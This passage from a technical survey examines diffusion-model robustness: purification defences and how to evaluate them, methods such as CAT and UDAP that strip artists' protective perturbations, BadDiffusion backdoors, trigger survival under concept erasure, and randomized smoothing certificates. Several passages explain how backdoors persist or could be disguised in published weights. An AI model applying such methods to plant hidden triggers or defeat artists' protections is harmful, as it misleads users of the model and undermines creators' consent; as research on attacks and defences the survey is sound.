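Liu and colleagues likewise found that a purifier using DDIM, which adds no fresh noise while denoising, lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew the noise added at the start. A purifier with the standard sampler kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising. ADDT improved accuracy even when the attacker knew all of this noise, so at least part of its benefit must come from better purification rather than from confusing the attacker.

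The higher figure applies to an attacker who has one attempt and can't predict the defender's random numbers. But many services let people submit a picture repeatedly. If a perturbed picture has a 10% chance of getting the wrong label each time, the chance of at least one wrong label in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An evaluation that purifies each picture only once can miss this risk. DiffHammer, an attack published in 2024, accounts for repeated submissions.

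### What remains when the randomness is known

The remaining 23.7% is real protection, but it does not come from restoring the original picture. Liu and Wei found that purification moves pictures further from the clean version. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average distance (the length of the difference) from 1.08 to 3.64.

For any fixed set of random draws, purification pulls slightly altered versions of a picture closer together. Liu and Wei measured the distance of many such versions from their common centre and found that purification reduced it from 1.004 to 0.241. The purified versions differ from the original but closely resemble one another, so a classifier is more likely to give them all the same label.

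Stronger noise compresses more. With the random draws fixed, robust accuracy was 8.6% when purification used 50 steps' worth of noise, 23.7% with 100 and 35.3% with 150. More noise also destroys more of the picture, which limits how much a user can add.

Newer purifiers try to get around that limit. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add much more noise than earlier methods and correct the image during denoising to keep it within a set range of distances from the input. They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 per pixel, 2.07 percentage points above the previous best, and a purification time of 1.08 seconds per image. Their sampler takes fewer than 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients.

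Nguyen and colleagues say that the result does not depend on obscuring the gradient. But they also conjecture that extra noise helps to mislead attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model, which is close to the effect that Liu and Wei warn about. Their headline figure comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that Li and colleagues found weaker than averaged gradient attacks against random defences. A test with the random draws fixed would show how much of the 44.23% comes from purification.

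Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that such difficulties led RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, to exclude defences that rely on randomness when they classify a picture. They tested a classifier built from a diffusion model's internal features, with the noise held fixed. It withstood small perturbations better than a normally trained classifier but still needed adversarial training to compete with robust ones. This fits Liu and Wei's finding that diffusion models provide some real robustness, though much less than the early purification results suggested.

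### When the perturbation protects the picture

In text-to-image systems, the person adding the perturbation is often an artist using a tool such as Glaze or Mist, and the person defending against it may be trying to copy the artist's style. A model that resists these perturbations can still learn that style.

*CAT* (2025), short for contrastive adversarial training, does this by changing the image autoencoder. It starts from the observation that protective perturbations work mainly by distorting the latent. For a protected picture $x_a$, an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$, the loss is

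$$\left\|\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x_a))-x_a\right\|^2$$

Minimising it teaches the autoencoder to compress the protected picture and recover it accurately. The target still contains the perturbation, but that does little harm because people can barely see it. The latent again represents the visible picture, so a denoiser fine-tuned on it can learn the artist's style.

Unlike the other forms of adversarial training, CAT does not search for a worst-case perturbation, because the artist has already supplied one. The copier only needs the autoencoder to handle a particular set of pictures. This makes the task easier, but gives little reason to expect robustness against a new perturbation designed with CAT in mind.

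CAT's robustness is in the autoencoder, and this loss does not train the denoiser, so CAT should help most against perturbations aimed at the encoder. In *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) sort protective tools by the part they attack. PID targets the encoder, Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser, and Mist targets both.

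The paper's own method, UDAP, cleans the pictures without changing the model. It runs the denoising process backwards to turn a picture into noise, then forwards to reconstruct it. Clean pictures come back almost unchanged, with an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.034 for pictures protected by Anti-DreamBooth, 0.056 for Mist and 0.669 for PID. UDAP adjusts the latent until the error falls to the level of a clean picture.

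Zheng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on small sets of photographs, each showing one person. When PID protected the photographs, a face detector found no face in 87% of the generated images. UDAP reduced this rate to 14% and DiffPure reduced it to 24%, while the rate for unprotected photographs was 9%. UDAP was less effective against MetaCloak, a tool designed to survive such countermeasures, reducing the rate from 73% to 24%. An artist who knew about UDAP could also search for a perturbation that keeps the reconstruction error low.

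Model developers could try to help artists instead. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) cite CAT as evidence that altering pictures offers limited protection once a copier controls the weights. They fine-tuned the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 so that any picture protected by Mist would turn into a high-contrast pattern. A copier who fine-tuned the encoder on pairs of clean and protected pictures removed this behaviour within one pass through the data.

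Kang and colleagues then trained the autoencoder against simulated versions of that attack, and the protection lasted through all 20 passes they tested. Ordinary pictures came out worse, with the match to the original autoencoder's reconstructions falling from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, or about 3.3 times the squared error. They describe the result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". Robustness in any openly published model has the same weakness, since a user who can fine-tune the weights may be able to train it away.

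### Altered prompts

An attacker who can only type a prompt acts through the text encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder would search for small changes to a prompt that greatly alter the encoder's output, then train the encoder to return nearly the same vectors for the changed prompt as for the original. Invariance is the right aim here, as it is for a classifier, because a few stray characters should not change the picture. But the training must exclude changes that alter the prompt's meaning. Replacing one letter turns "cat" into "car", and if the encoder returned nearly the same vectors for both, the model would draw the wrong thing.

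A robust text encoder would not protect the denoiser from people who run the model themselves, because they can skip the encoder and supply the vectors directly. The denoiser has to resist such attacks itself. *Finding DoRI* (2025) uses this kind of attack to look for memorised training images, adjusting random vectors until the model reproduces a particular photograph.

Adversarial fine-tuning on such vectors cut the memorisation rate from 1.00 to 0.27 after five epochs and to 0.10 after 40. Image quality and prompt matching worsened only slightly, with FID rising from 14.44 to 15.56 and the prompt-matching score falling from 0.32 to 0.31. Training on large shifts at every noise level damaged Briglia and colleagues' images far more. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on these vectors has a much narrower aim, to stop the model reproducing certain pictures.

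## Does adversarial training keep a trigger out, or remove one?

No published experiment seems to have trained a denoiser on perturbed noisy images and then measured whether a planted trigger still works. Briglia and colleagues tested no backdoored model, and Chou and colleagues did not try this kind of training against their own attack. Any answer about triggers in the seed noise is therefore an inference. The formulas suggest that equivariance training could weaken a BadDiffusion backdoor if a user applied it to a downloaded model, but it might also have no effect on the trigger. There is some direct evidence about triggers in prompts, and it is discouraging.

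### Equivariance and the backdoor need different answers

BadDiffusion works because the denoiser counts only part of the trigger as noise. On a poisoned example, the trigger $r$ shifts the noisy image by $(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r$. An equivariant denoiser would raise its noise estimate by that shift divided by $s_t$, the weight on the noise. The attacker trains the denoiser to raise it by $c_t r$ instead. The share of the trigger that the backdoored denoiser counts as noise is therefore

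$$\frac{c_t\,s_t}{1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}=\frac{1+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

At step 1000, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is 0.006 and $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is 0.99, so the share is 51%. At step 1 the two are equal, so the share is 100% and the conflict disappears.

At step 1000, a pixel with a trigger value of 1 and a noise draw of 0.8 has a noisy value of about 1.8. An equivariant denoiser would return about 1.8 for that pixel, while BadDiffusion trains the model to return about 1.3.

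The lower estimate keeps the trigger in the image longer. The table compares the two denoisers when the attacker adds the trigger to the seed noise.

| Step | Share of the trigger that BadDiffusion counts as noise | Trigger left in the image, equivariant denoiser | Trigger left in the image, BadDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 51% | 100% | 99% |
| 750 | 53% | 11% | 94% |
| 500 | 64% | 2% | 72% |
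| 250 | 86% | 0.4% | 28% |

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this gradual removal a "trigger shift". The later steps of a backdoored model probably depend on it, since in training they always received an image that still contained much of the trigger. If fine-tuning made the denoiser equivariant only above step 750, about a ninth of the trigger would be left by that step, and the unchanged later steps might not react to it. This is the best theoretical reason to expect some protection.

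One experiment supports it indirectly. Chou and colleagues weakened their backdoor by clipping the implied clean picture to the normal pixel range at every step, but they left the mechanism to future work. The example above suggests one. The backdoored noise estimate of 1.3 leaves 0.5, which the sampler divides by about 0.006 to get a clean value of about 78. Clipping cuts this to 1, which corresponds to a noise estimate of 1.79 and so counts nearly the whole trigger as noise. At the noisiest steps, clipping therefore has almost the same effect on the trigger as equivariance would.

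Clipping had a large effect when the trigger was a grey square, the target was a hat and 20% of the training data was poisoned. It raised the error between triggered images and the target from 0.00001 to 0.109, while the FID of ordinary images barely changed, from 8.89 to 8.90. More of the backdoor survived clipping when poisoning was heavier. With a different target and 70% of the data poisoned, triggered images still had a similarity of 0.59 to the target, compared with 0.997 without clipping. Chou and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the clipping could get around it.

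### Is the trigger small enough for the training to cover?

Perturbations in Briglia and colleagues' training can move each value of the noisy image by up to $s_t^2+\kappa u$. That is about 1.03 at step 1000 and falls to about 0.03, or 8/255, at the end. BadDiffusion's trigger fades as well. If no trigger value exceeds 1 in size, the shift at step $t$ is at most $1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and

$$s_t^2 = 1-\bar\alpha_t=(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})(1+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$$

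So a patch with ordinary pixel values lies inside the training range at every step. At step 500, for example, the trigger shifts a pixel by at most 0.72, and the limit is 0.95. At step 250, the largest shift is 0.28 and the limit is 0.51.

The trigger's length is not unusual either. The illustrative 14-by-14 patch has a length of 24, while a random training shift at step 1000 typically has a length of 33. Truong and Le's faint triggers change no value by more than 0.15, well within the limit of 1.03. The main exception is the trigger that Li, Ma and Cheng redraw for each sample, because about 30% of its values would exceed that limit.

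If the denoiser were exactly equivariant, it follows from the algebra that a trigger inside this range would not change the finished image. The shift would shrink at every step and stay within the range, and each implied clean picture would be the same with and without the trigger. But no useful denoiser is exactly equivariant, because it would make the same picture every time. Training can only bring a denoiser closer to equivariance, and how close it comes in the direction of the trigger is unknown.

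### Why the training might miss the trigger

A 32 by 32 pixel image has 3072 values, so training tries very few of the possible patterns of change. The chance that a random start moves all 588 values under the illustrative patch in the trigger's direction is $2^{-588}$, or about 1 in $10^{177}$. Briglia and colleagues centre the random start on zero because a shift with a non-zero mean would bias the noise estimate. A trigger in the seed noise is such a shift, because it is the same every time.

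An ordinary denoiser responds largely correctly to patterns that were absent from its training. At step 1000 the image is almost entirely noise, so returning nearly the whole input is a good response to any pattern. But the attacker has trained the denoiser to make an exception for one pattern. Whether training on other patterns would remove that exception depends on how the network generalises, which we can't determine from the formulas.

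The gradient step, which should make the search more efficient, may steer it the wrong way. It increases $J$, the total change in the denoiser's output. For the illustrative patch at step 1000, an equivariant denoiser's output would change by the whole shift, giving $J$ = 588. BadDiffusion's changes by only half as much, giving $J$ = 147. The backdoor is therefore a direction in which the output changes unusually little, and a search for large changes would tend to avoid it. (A real network may respond unevenly on the way to the full trigger, so the search could still come across it.)

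*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) raises a similar concern about classifiers, based on standard gradient attacks against backdoored ones. Such an attack can reach the backdoor's label through an unrelated weakness in the classifier, and its failure does not rule out a backdoor. The paper also found that a backdoor can respond to patterns other than the attacker's original trigger, so training a model to ignore that trigger may leave the backdoor usable.

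Equivariance training has a different problem at the later steps. At step 250, the attacker's target has a weight of 0.72 in a poisoned example and is quite clearly visible. The training perturbs ordinary photographs, so it never uses such an image unless the target resembles the training data. An ordinary photograph with the right perturbation looks like a poisoned example only near the start of sampling, when the target is invisible.

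An attacker could exploit this by planting a backdoor for the DDIM sampler. When the sampler takes small steps, the correction that Li, Ma and Cheng derived raises the noise estimate by about $s_t r$, which is $1+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ times what equivariance requires. This ratio is 1.006 at step 1000, 1.28 at step 500 and 1.72 at step 250. Such a backdoor therefore almost satisfies the equivariance loss at the noisiest steps. It conflicts strongly with the loss at less noisy steps, where training on ordinary photographs would not include the poisoned inputs.

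At step 1000, a difference of only 0.6% in the noise estimate can produce a different picture, because the sampler divides it by 0.006 to obtain the implied picture. Different draws of ordinary seed noise also produce different pictures this way, so a penalty strong enough to remove such small differences would also remove the variety of the images. Clipping would do little against this version of the backdoor, because the picture it implies, $y-(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r$, stays close to the normal pixel range.

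### How much poison would outweigh the penalty?

If a training run contained both BadDiffusion's loss and the equivariance loss, the two would pull the denoiser's answer towards a compromise. Let $p$ be the share of examples with the backdoor's target, and $q$ the share whose equivariance shift happens to match the trigger. At step 1000 the equivariance term has a weight of about 0.5. With squared errors, the best answer is a weighted average, and the share of the trigger that the denoiser counts as noise would be

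$$\frac{0.5\,p+0.5\,q}{p+0.5\,q}$$

With 10% poison and no shifts that match the trigger, the share is 50%, as the attacker intended. If 1% of all examples had a matching shift, the share would rise to 52%. Reaching 75%, halfway to full equivariance, would require matching shifts in 20% of all examples, far more than random shifts would produce.

The formula also shows why training on clean data is more promising. When $p$ is zero, nothing counteracts the matching shifts, so even a few would eventually move the answer to 100%. The calculation is simplified because it treats the answer to triggered noise as separate from all other answers, although one set of weights produces them all.

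### Who carries out the training?

An attacker who releases trained weights decides how to train them, and would have no reason to include a loss that weakens the backdoor. They could even disguise the backdoor by applying the equivariance loss only to clean examples, which might produce a model that withstands the attack inside the sampling loop but still generates the target when the trigger is present. A claim that a published model is adversarially trained would therefore not be evidence that it is free of backdoors.

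When an honest developer trains on poisoned data, the denoiser can hardly learn to link a pattern in the seed noise with a target, because the developer's own program draws the noise independently of the photographs. This is why BadDiffusion needs control of the noising process and the loss. Poisoned data can still link a word to a picture, and the equivariance loss doesn't prevent this because it compares the denoiser's outputs for two noisy images under the same prompt. A model that draws a cartoon cat when prompted for a deer can satisfy the loss as well as one that draws a deer.

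The remaining case is a user who downloads a model and fine-tunes it before use. The conflict between the losses would then help the user, because the attacker is no longer supplying poisoned examples. Briglia and colleagues' fine-tuning on noisy faces shows that their loss can change a model's behaviour late in training. But the noise appeared in every image, so every training example helped to correct it. A dormant backdoor causes no error on ordinary examples, so training on them may not remove it.

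A direct test on CIFAR-10 would take little compute. A researcher could fine-tune three copies of a model with a BadDiffusion backdoor on the same clean photographs: one with the ordinary loss, one with random shifts and one with adversarial shifts. Measuring the triggered images from each copy with both the standard sampler and DDIM would show whether equivariance adds anything to ordinary fine-tuning. A fourth copy, trained on shifts with a fixed mean, such as randomly placed patches, would show whether the choice of direction is the main obstacle.

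### Planted words survive a search over prompts

The closest direct evidence comes from concept erasure, which fine-tunes a text-to-image model so that it can no longer draw a particular person, object or kind of content. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger for the unwanted subject, then applied six erasure methods. Three of these, RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn, are adversarial, meaning that they search for other inputs that bring the subject back and change the model to block those too. Receler searches over prompts, and AdvUnlearn applies the same idea to the text encoder.

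Braun and colleagues used the meaningless string "rhwPpSuE" as a trigger, partly because nobody would type it by accident. They planted triggers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 at four depths: through the training data alone, in the text encoder, in the cross-attention layers, or throughout the denoiser. The deepest version trains the model so that its noise estimate for the trigger matches a clean model's estimate for the unwanted subject:

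$$\left\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\dagger)\right\|^2$$

where $\theta^*$ are the clean model's weights, $c_e$ is the subject and $\dagger$ is the trigger. Two more terms keep the model's behaviour unchanged for other subjects and for an empty prompt.

After erasure, models with the deepest version of the attack still produced the erased object 71.6% of the time on average and 94.4% at most. Poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data, without access to the weights, achieved rates of up to 92.7% for objects and 80.2% for celebrities. These figures cover all six erasure methods, and the highest rates may come from the weaker ones, but Braun and colleagues found that triggers also survived the adversarial methods.

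The same kind of erasure can work very well against prompts that an attacker finds afterwards. *BARRIER* (2026) reports that one prompt-searching attack aimed at producing nudity succeeded 90.27% of the time on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.40% of the time after AdvUnlearn. A second attack's success rate fell from 90.52% to zero. A third attack still succeeded 66.31% of the time against AdvUnlearn, but only 4.21% of the time against STEREO, another adversarially trained method. Image quality fell slightly, with FID rising from 14.13 to between 15.70 and 15.84.

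The two papers use different subjects and measures, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, this contrast would be expected if adversarial training protects mainly against inputs that its own search can find. A search for prompts that evoke nudity has no obvious way to find a random string, and a search for large changes in the noise estimate has no obvious way to find a patch. These experiments do not show what would happen with a search over noisy images, and the erasure methods aimed to remove a subject rather than a trigger.

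### Classifiers can become more vulnerable or less

Researchers have tested adversarial training against backdoors much more thoroughly in classifiers. Weng and colleagues reported in 2020 that it can make a classifier memorize a trigger better. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites that study and four later ones as generally finding that robustness to some adversarial attacks can come with greater vulnerability to backdoors.

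In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on what the training perturbs and by how much. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from scratch on poisoned photographs. One trigger was a 3-by-3 checkerboard in 0.5% of the photographs, all from the target class. Another was a picture of Hello Kitty blended faintly into 5% of the photographs, which the attacker also relabelled. They tried the usual adversarial training, which changes each pixel within a set limit, and spatial training, which moves pixels to warp the picture slightly.

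| Trigger | Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Adversarial, 12/255 per pixel | about 80% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Adversarial, 16/255 per pixel | about 70% | close to 0% |
| Checkerboard | Adversarial warps | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Checkerboard | Random warps | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Hello Kitty | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
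| Hello Kitty | Adversarial, 4/255 per pixel | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Hello Kitty | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |

Adversarial training with larger perturbations, up to 12/255, made the checkerboard trigger more effective, which agrees with Weng and colleagues. Beyond that, the effect reversed, so Gao and colleagues call the earlier finding incomplete.

A likely explanation is that small pixel changes spoil the faint textures an ordinary classifier partly relies on but leave a black-and-white checkerboard intact, so the checkerboard becomes one of the most dependable clues to the label. Warping distorts the checkerboard, so the classifier learns not to depend on it. Small pixel changes more easily disrupt a faint picture spread over the whole image, and warps alone did not work well against that trigger.

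Since a developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined warps with pixel changes of up to 2/255. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.88% of the time. The protection also lowered accuracy there by about 20 percentage points, to around 56%.

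*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) creates poisoned examples during training, rather than perturbing pictures in general, and teaches the classifier to withstand them. This method defended image classifiers against several kinds of poisoning. Together, these results suggest that adversarial training helps when its perturbations disrupt the attacker's pattern, but can do harm when they disrupt the rest of the image instead.

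On this view, a denoiser has one advantage over a classifier, because a patch far outside the classifier's training range can be well inside the denoiser's. At step 1000, Briglia and colleagues' limit of 1.03 corresponds to 131 of the 255 brightness levels, compared with 16 in the largest per-pixel setting that Gao and colleagues tried.

Other differences make the classifier results a poor guide. In those studies the attacker altered only the data and an honest developer chose the training, whereas BadDiffusion's attacker chooses both. Warping, the best defence against patches, also has no simple counterpart for noisy images. It mixes the values of neighbouring pixels, which are independent in ordinary noise, so warped noise would no longer look like the noise that the denoiser must predict. Nobody has checked whether equivariance training could strengthen a backdoor, as small pixel changes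 did in classifiers. It may not, because a denoiser has no label for which the trigger could become the most dependable clue.

### Perturbing the weights instead of the image

Chou and colleagues tried one adversarial method, adversarial neuron pruning, on BadDiffusion. Wu and Wang developed it for classifiers, and it looks for a worst-case disturbance of the network's weights instead of its input. It relies on the idea that the right disturbance makes a backdoored classifier assign the target label to everything. A defender can then find the neurons responsible and remove them.

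For a denoiser, the equivalent would be the disturbed model producing the target picture without the trigger. Chou and colleagues measured how close the disturbed model's images came to the true target. The original method scales each weight by a relative amount, which made the gradients explode, so they first had to limit the absolute size of the disturbance and switch to a different optimiser.

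The results varied greatly with the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the disturbance. These are the errors for a model with 5% poison after each pass through the data:

| Learning rate | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.114 | 0.135 | 0.151 | 0.158 | 0.163 |
| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.106 |
| 0.00005 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.042 |

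At a rate of 0.0001, the images approached the target by the third pass and then turned plain black, which has an error of 0.106. At 0.0002, the error grew from the start, rising from 0.114 to 0.163. Chou and colleagues write that it "explodes", which overstates the rise, but the method clearly failed at that setting. With 50% poison and a rate of 0.0001, the error fell to 0.013 on the third pass and jumped to 0.106 on the fourth.

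Larger disturbances usually recovered the target better. With a 5% poison rate, raising the disturbance limit from 1 to 4 reduced the best error from 0.056 to 0.016 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but increased it from 0.027 to 0.060 at 0.0002. A defender would have trouble choosing between these runs, because calculating the error requires the target picture, which only the attacker has. Someone who saw a shape emerge on the third pass and vanish on the fifth might suspect a backdoor, but could not be sure.

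This experiment tested detection. Chou and colleagues give no results for pruning, so the experiment does not show whether removing neurons would disable the backdoor. They also did not train the denoiser to withstand anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about equivariance training.

### Losses that give odd examples less influence

Another possible defence changes how strongly unusual training examples affect the model. The ordinary loss squares each error, so a few very wrong predictions can dominate an update. Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, replace the square with

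$$H_\delta(x)=\delta\sqrt{x^2+\delta^2}-\delta^2$$

where $x$ is the error in one value. For errors much smaller than $\delta$ this is close to $x^2/2$, and for much larger ones it grows only in proportion to $x$. They set $\delta$ to 0.1 at the noisiest step and let it rise to 1 by the end of generation. Odd examples therefore have least influence early on, while the last steps still learn fine detail in nearly the ordinary way. The opposite schedule gave their worst results.

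Khrapov and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven small sets of 6 to 17 images, after replacing up to 45% of each set with off-topic pictures. They scored the change in similarity to the clean images, compared with a model trained only on clean images. At 45% corruption, the new loss did better on five of the seven sets. For one artist's style the score improved from −0.42 to −0.11, but for a toy it worsened from 0.00 to −0.22. They did not test the loss against the leading poisoning attacks, because they thought this would look like an attempt to remove artists' protection.

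The loss would probably make a backdoor slower to plant. Before a denoiser has learned BadDiffusion's target, its error on a trigger pixel of value 1 at step 1000 is about 0.5. An error affects the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss. With $\delta$ = 0.1, that slope is 0.5/√26 = 0.098, about a fifth of the 0.5 it would be with half the squared error as the loss. Clean examples at that step have much smaller errors, so their effect on the weights would hardly change.

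Slowing the planting of a backdoor does not necessarily prevent it. Off-topic pictures are outliers because the training data also contains clean pictures that teach the model a different output for the same kind of input. But when an input contains the trigger, it almost always comes from a poisoned example, so the backdoor's output minimises the loss on such inputs, whatever the shape of the loss. An attacker might only have to train for longer, and one who controls the training can keep the squared error.

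Li, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Diffusion*, instead use training examples that each come with an estimate of how noisy they are. The noise already in an example counts towards the amount that the schedule would add, and the model trains on a noisy example only at steps that call for more noise than it already has. If the existing noise is Gaussian and the estimate is right, the example has exactly the same distribution at those steps as a clean one would, so it cannot mislead the model. They proved this, and tested the method on tables and time series rather than images. Neither condition is likely to hold for poisoned data, because a trigger is a fixed pattern and the attacker has every reason to make the altered examples look reliable.

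## What does a certificate guarantee when it relies on a denoiser?

A certificate gives a proven limit on what a perturbation can do, which adversarial training does not. Some of the best certificates for image classifiers rely on the denoiser from a diffusion model. Such a certificate remains valid even if the denoiser contains a backdoor, but it offers no protection against triggers larger than the certified radius.

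### The randomized smoothing theorem

Randomized smoothing labels a picture $x$ by a majority vote over noisy copies. Call the original classifier $f$, the smoothed one $g$ and the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise $\sigma$. Suppose that $f$ gives the most common label with probability at least $p_A$ and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ then gives the same label to $x+\delta$ for every perturbation $\delta$ of length below

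$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 because 99% of draws from a standard Gaussian fall below 2.33. In practice, users set $p_B$ to its largest possible value, $1-p_A$, which makes the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

With only two labels, A and B, the proof looks for the least robust classifier that fits the facts:

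1. The noisy copies of $x$ form a Gaussian cloud centred on $x$. The noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form an identical cloud, shifted by $\delta$.
2. Suppose $f$ returns A on a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. Among all classifiers with that share, find the one that returns A least often on the shifted cloud.
3. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *UniCR* (2022) states in full, this classifier returns A wherever a point is sufficiently more likely under the original cloud than under the shifted one. For two Gaussians of equal spread, those points all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$.
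4. Along the direction of $\delta$, the clouds are two bell curves of standard deviation $\sigma$ whose centres are $\|\delta\|$ apart. The boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original centre, so the share of the shifted cloud on the A side is $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\right)$.
5. This share exceeds one half when $\|\delta\|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ returns A at least as often, so the majority cannot change within that distance.

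When the random seed takes the place of the added noise, the expression in step 4 also limits the effect of very faint triggers in seed noise.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. For any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its label. A real network may well withstand more, but proving it would require more information than these probabilities. Related work that they cite also implies that the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ changes gradually between nearby pictures. If a picture has a radius of 1.0, any picture at a distance of 0.3 from it has a radius of at least 0.7 for the same label.

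The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it holds for any network structure and any training.

### Estimating the majority

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the user has to estimate it. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, a program classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence bound on that label's probability. If the bound is above one half, the program puts it into the formula and returns a radius. Otherwise, it returns no certificate. With their settings, the program has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the label can change.

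The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/100000}$, or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8$\sigma$. With 10,000 copies, the cap is 3.2$\sigma$. A user who wants a larger radius must add more noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without random sampling, argues that even a 0.1% failure rate is too high for security-critical uses and that thousands of runs per picture require too much computation. Labeling a picture takes far fewer copies than certifying the label. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to label an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds, whereas certifying it took 110 seconds. An attacker may still be able to make the classifier abstain by finding a perturbation just inside the radius that leaves the majority too narrow for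 100 copies to detect.

A certificate shows that a label is stable but not that it is correct. As *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out, a classifier that gives every picture the same label has a valid certificate at every radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that get the correct label and a certificate at a given radius. Calculating it requires the correct labels, which a user with a new picture does not have.

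### Putting a denoiser in front

Ordinary classifiers do badly on the noisy copies. For a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a typical length of 28, while the certified radius is usually around 1 or less. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on noisy pictures. Denoised smoothing instead cleans each copy with a denoiser and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together form the function $f$, and the theorem holds for any $f$, so the proof still holds.

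Early versions needed a specially trained denoiser. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, showed that a published diffusion model works better. Smoothing adds noise to a picture at full strength, whereas a diffusion model expects a picture that has faded by a factor of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. Multiplying the noisy copy by that factor gives noise of standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The model expects $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so the two match when

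$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

The noise level therefore determines which diffusion step to use. Suppose a user chooses $\sigma$ = 0.5, with pixel values from −1 to 1:

1. Solving the equation gives $\bar\alpha_t=1/(1+0.25)=0.8$. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, this is about step 145.
2. The program adds noise of standard deviation 0.5 to the picture and multiplies the result by √0.8 = 0.894. The noise now has a standard deviation of 0.447, which is √0.2, as the denoiser expects.
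3. The denoiser estimates the noise once, and the program computes the clean picture that this estimate implies.
4. The classifier labels that picture.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for all the noisy copies. If the lower bound on the majority is 99%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. At 90% it would be 0.64, and at 60% only 0.13.

At worst, a perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce the 99% majority to 91%, one of length 1.0 could reduce it to 63%, and one of length 1.16 could reduce it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

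Published results use pixel values from 0 to 1. Lengths on that scale are half as large as on the denoiser's own scale, so this radius would be 0.58. Published noise levels are also on the 0-to-1 scale, so a published $\sigma$ of 0.5 is 1.0 on the denoiser's scale, which gives $\bar\alpha_t$ = 0.5 and a step of about 260. Lengths in the rest of this section are on the 0-to-1 scale.

Step 3 uses the denoiser only once, although generating a picture uses it many times. Carlini and colleagues found that the full process produced sharper pictures but often added details that changed what the picture showed, because every denoising step adds fresh noise. A single estimate is blurrier but more faithful. It is also much faster, processing 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second, including classification, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

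They also tried a sampler that adds no fresh noise and calls the denoiser 35 times. At $\sigma$ = 0.5, this sampler raised one classifier's accuracy on the denoised pictures from 64.0% to 73.0%, so the single estimate's main advantage is speed.

Diffusion models are good at this task, seemingly because they are trained on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise of 0.5 and another on the full range. On pictures with noise of 0.5, a classifier labelled 60.1% correctly after the first denoiser cleaned them and 72.3% after the second did.

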